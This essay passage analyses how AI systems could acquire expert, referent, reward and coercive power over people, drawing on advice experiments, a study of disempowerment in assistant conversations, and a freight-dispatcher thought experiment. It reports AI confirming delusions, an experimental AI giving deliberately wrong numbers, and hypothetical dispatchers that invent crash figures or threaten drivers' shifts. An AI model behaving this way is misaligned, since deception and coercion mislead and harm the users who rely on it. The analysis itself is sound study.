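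The AI's advice was always sound, but refusing it wasn't always a mistake, because each problem had two good answers and if a participant had already picked one, the AI recommended the other. The study also measured how much participants thought they knew, which may differ from how much they actually knew.

Another group used an AI that gave no advice on two of the earlier decisions. In this group, self-rated experts accepted the final recommendations 53.3 percent of the time and the others 68.1 percent. Acceptance rose much more among experts than it fell among the others, and the fall could have been chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constantly weighing advice against their own judgment tires confident people.

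The participants had read that this AI would give advice when its input was judged beneficial. In fact, the researchers had chosen at random which decisions would get no advice, so the AI may have gained expert power by appearing selective. Another possible explanation is that self-rated experts resented needless correction. On two of the decisions where one group got no advice, the other group's AI recommended the alternative good answer, even to people who had already chosen well.

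Knowing the subject helps people most when the AI is wrong. In the used-car study, people with more car expertise were more likely to override wrong advice. Someone who knows what a worn clutch costs can check the AI's advice against the car, while someone who doesn't can judge it only by how trustworthy the AI seems.

### When nobody can check the reasons

Informational power becomes expert power when the target can no longer check the reasons. The truck driver who trusted his doctor's figures on strokes was already partly in this position. If he couldn't follow her argument at all, he would be taking all of it on trust, however many reasons she gave.

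AI can bring people to this point quickly because it produces reasons faster than they can check them. In the experiments with elite debaters, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, which would take more than an hour to check at two minutes each. A listener who checks three and accepts the rest is relying mostly on the AI's reputation, even if he feels that the evidence convinced him.

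Someone who accepted an argument on trust has to reconsider it when the source turns out to be unreliable. They also won't notice if the source gets worse. If a company replaced a careful model with a careless one, users who never checked the first model's reasoning might follow the new one just as readily.

Mathematics and computer science face an unusual version of this problem because the authors themselves may not understand the reasons. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organizers feared that such authors would be unable to answer basic questions at their talks. They also expected a flood of submissions. STOC lists 1,665 for 2027, compared with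 about 800 in each of the two previous years.

One of the new rules requires authors to explain each paper on video. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for 20 to 30 minutes on the main ideas of the proof, its difficulties and why the result matters. An author must appear in the recording. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

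The rule is meant to ensure that at least one person understands the reasons for a result and can explain them. It doesn't test whether the result is true. A computer can check a formal proof, which may give readers excellent grounds to believe a theorem that nobody can explain to them. A video is also an imperfect test of understanding, since an author could rehearse an AI-written script and viewers can't interrupt a recording with questions. The organizers describe their new rules as experiments.

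### Why expertise and information come easily to AI

Expertise and information are probably the easiest bases for an AI to acquire, because they require no office, force or property. A supervisor needs a budget to pay bonuses and a way to see who has earned them, while an AI that explains something needs only a willing reader, and it can give the same explanation to millions of people at once. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone.

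People also seek out this kind of influence. Someone who asks an AI whether a used car is overpriced wants the answer to affect his decision, and each answer that proves right gives him more reason to ask again. The persuasion and advice experiments show that AI already has both bases to some degree.

But the bases an AI can acquire most easily may not be the strongest, and it could gain the others through the people and institutions that use it.

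| Base | What an AI would need | What could end its power |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Reasons the target can follow | A better argument |
| Expert | A reputation for being right | Errors that people notice |
| Referent | Users who feel attached to it | Disappointment, or a change in the product |
| Legitimate | A role that people accept | The institution taking the role back |
| Reward | Control over money, work or access | Someone revoking that control |
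| Coercive | Control over a loss the target fears, and a way to observe him | Someone revoking that control, or the target escaping |

### How AI could gain the other bases

An AI can reward people with money it doesn't own. Suppose a publisher lets an AI agent approve translators' invoices, and a translator notices that it approves hers within a day when she accepts rush jobs but takes up to a month when she doesn't. If she thinks the agent decides, it has reward and coercive power over her in French and Raven's sense, because they define power by what the target expects. If she thinks a manager reviews each invoice, she will attribute that power to the manager.

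Software could also remove coercion's main weakness, which is that threats work poorly when the influencer can't see what the target does. A human supervisor can't watch all the time, but the monitoring programs that many employers already use can count keystrokes at any hour. An agent that could read those counts and also cut someone's pay would have both the surveillance and the punishment that a threat requires. This argument rests on how coercion works. The experiments on advice didn't test how people would respond to an AI that controlled their wages.

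Legitimate power can come from a procedure. Berger and colleagues propose one in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. When there are only two possible answers, this amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI. The researchers calculated that, on each of their ten datasets, this procedure would have been more accurate than letting people accept or reject AI advice. The overall gain was about 4.5 percentage points.

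Under this procedure, the AI doesn't have to persuade anyone. If two doctors disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, the AI casts the deciding vote, and the patient accepts the result because it is the hospital's diagnosis. The AI can't outvote both doctors, so at least one doctor agrees with every diagnosis. A hospital that wants fewer mistakes has a good reason to give an AI this much authority.

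Institutions can also delegate power without meaning to. STOC lets its reviewers use AI but expects it to support their judgment, not replace it. A reviewer who copies an AI's verdict gives the AI the conference's power to accept or reject a paper, and the author may never know.

There is more direct evidence that people become attached to AI or treat it as an authority. Sharma and colleagues, two of them at the AI company Anthropic, used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025. They looked for signs of what they call disempowerment, meaning that a conversation might lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

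In some conversations, users called the AI "Master" or "owner", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it "you know better than me". This mixes legitimate power with expert power. Others described a bond so strong that they no longer knew who they were without it, which is an extreme form of referent power. Some had the AI write their romantic messages word for word and tell them when to send each one. A few later regretted this, saying things like "it wasn't me".

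Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases daily. Signs that someone had acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. The true figures are probably higher, since people who regret following an AI's advice may not return to say so.

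Among conversations that already carried some risk, signs of actual disempowerment were more common when the user was attached to the AI or treated it as an authority. Both factors were more strongly associated with actual disempowerment than the user's dependence on the AI or vulnerability were. This doesn't prove that attachment gave the AI its influence, because a lonely person in a crisis may be more likely both to become attached and to act on bad advice. Claude is a general-purpose assistant, and an app designed for companionship would presumably have more attached users.

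In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. We would expect this of soft power, since its targets don't feel pressured. So a company that trains its AI on users' approval may unintentionally strengthen the AI's power over some of them.

### What a count of outcomes leaves out

If AI could hold any of the six bases, measuring its power takes more than counting how often it gets its way. Dahl's definition of power, getting someone to do what he otherwise wouldn't, would allow such a count. Suppose a freight company wants its drivers to take a long break every afternoon, and 30 of the 100 drivers at each of its three depots already do. The company puts a different AI dispatcher in charge of each depot.

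One dispatcher uses the trucks' trackers to find drivers who skip the break and gives them fewer shifts the next week. A second shows drivers accurate figures on tiredness and crashes. A third shows them figures it has invented. Soon 80 drivers at each depot take the break. Then the trackers fail for a month, and the drivers know it. Later, a newspaper checks the figures.

| Drivers who take the break | Threat of fewer shifts | True figures | Invented figures |
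|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dispatcher | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| With the dispatcher | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Score if we count only outcomes | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| While the trackers are down | 35 | 78 | 78 |
| After the newspaper's report | 80 | 78 | 35 |

All three dispatchers changed what 50 drivers did, so they score the same on a count of outcomes. That count doesn't distinguish a driver who is afraid of losing work from one who has learned something about crashes. The company would find out the difference only when the trackers failed or the newspaper published its report.

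If the company recorded the base of power, it would know what each dispatcher's influence depends on and who could stop it. A manager can end the threat by taking away the dispatcher's control over shifts, but that would not stop the invented figures. By recording the need for surveillance, the company would learn that 45 of the drivers at the first depot comply only while the trackers work. By recording the accuracy of the information, it could distinguish the other two depots from each other before the newspaper did.

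A good outcome can also hide inaccurate information. In some rounds of the forecasting experiment, the company AI deliberately gave a wrong number to cancel out the personal AI's error. If the right answer was 500 and the personal AI gave 540, the company AI gave 460. Participants didn't know this. Their final forecasts were off by 24.9 on average, compared with 30.3 when the company AI gave its ordinary advice, though the difference could be due to chance. A measure based on outcomes would count the company AI's advice as helpful, but a participant who passed its number on to a colleague would be spreading a deliberately wrong figure.

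The base of power behind a driver's compliance is hard to record because drivers may not know or admit why they take the break. The dispatcher's records could also mislead. If its threat to cut shifts worked on every driver, the dispatcher would never have to cut any, and the records would show no punishments even though the threat was why drivers complied.

The scheme that Sharma and colleagues use would catch the invented figures, because it assesses whether people's beliefs are accurate, but it might miss the threat. They write that people can be empowered within harsh constraints, and give a prisoner as an example of someone whose freedom is limited. A driver who knows exactly what the dispatcher will do to him, and sensibly takes his break to keep his shifts, has accurate beliefs and may be acting on his own values. Someone would have to record the threat itself to see that the dispatcher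 has power over him.
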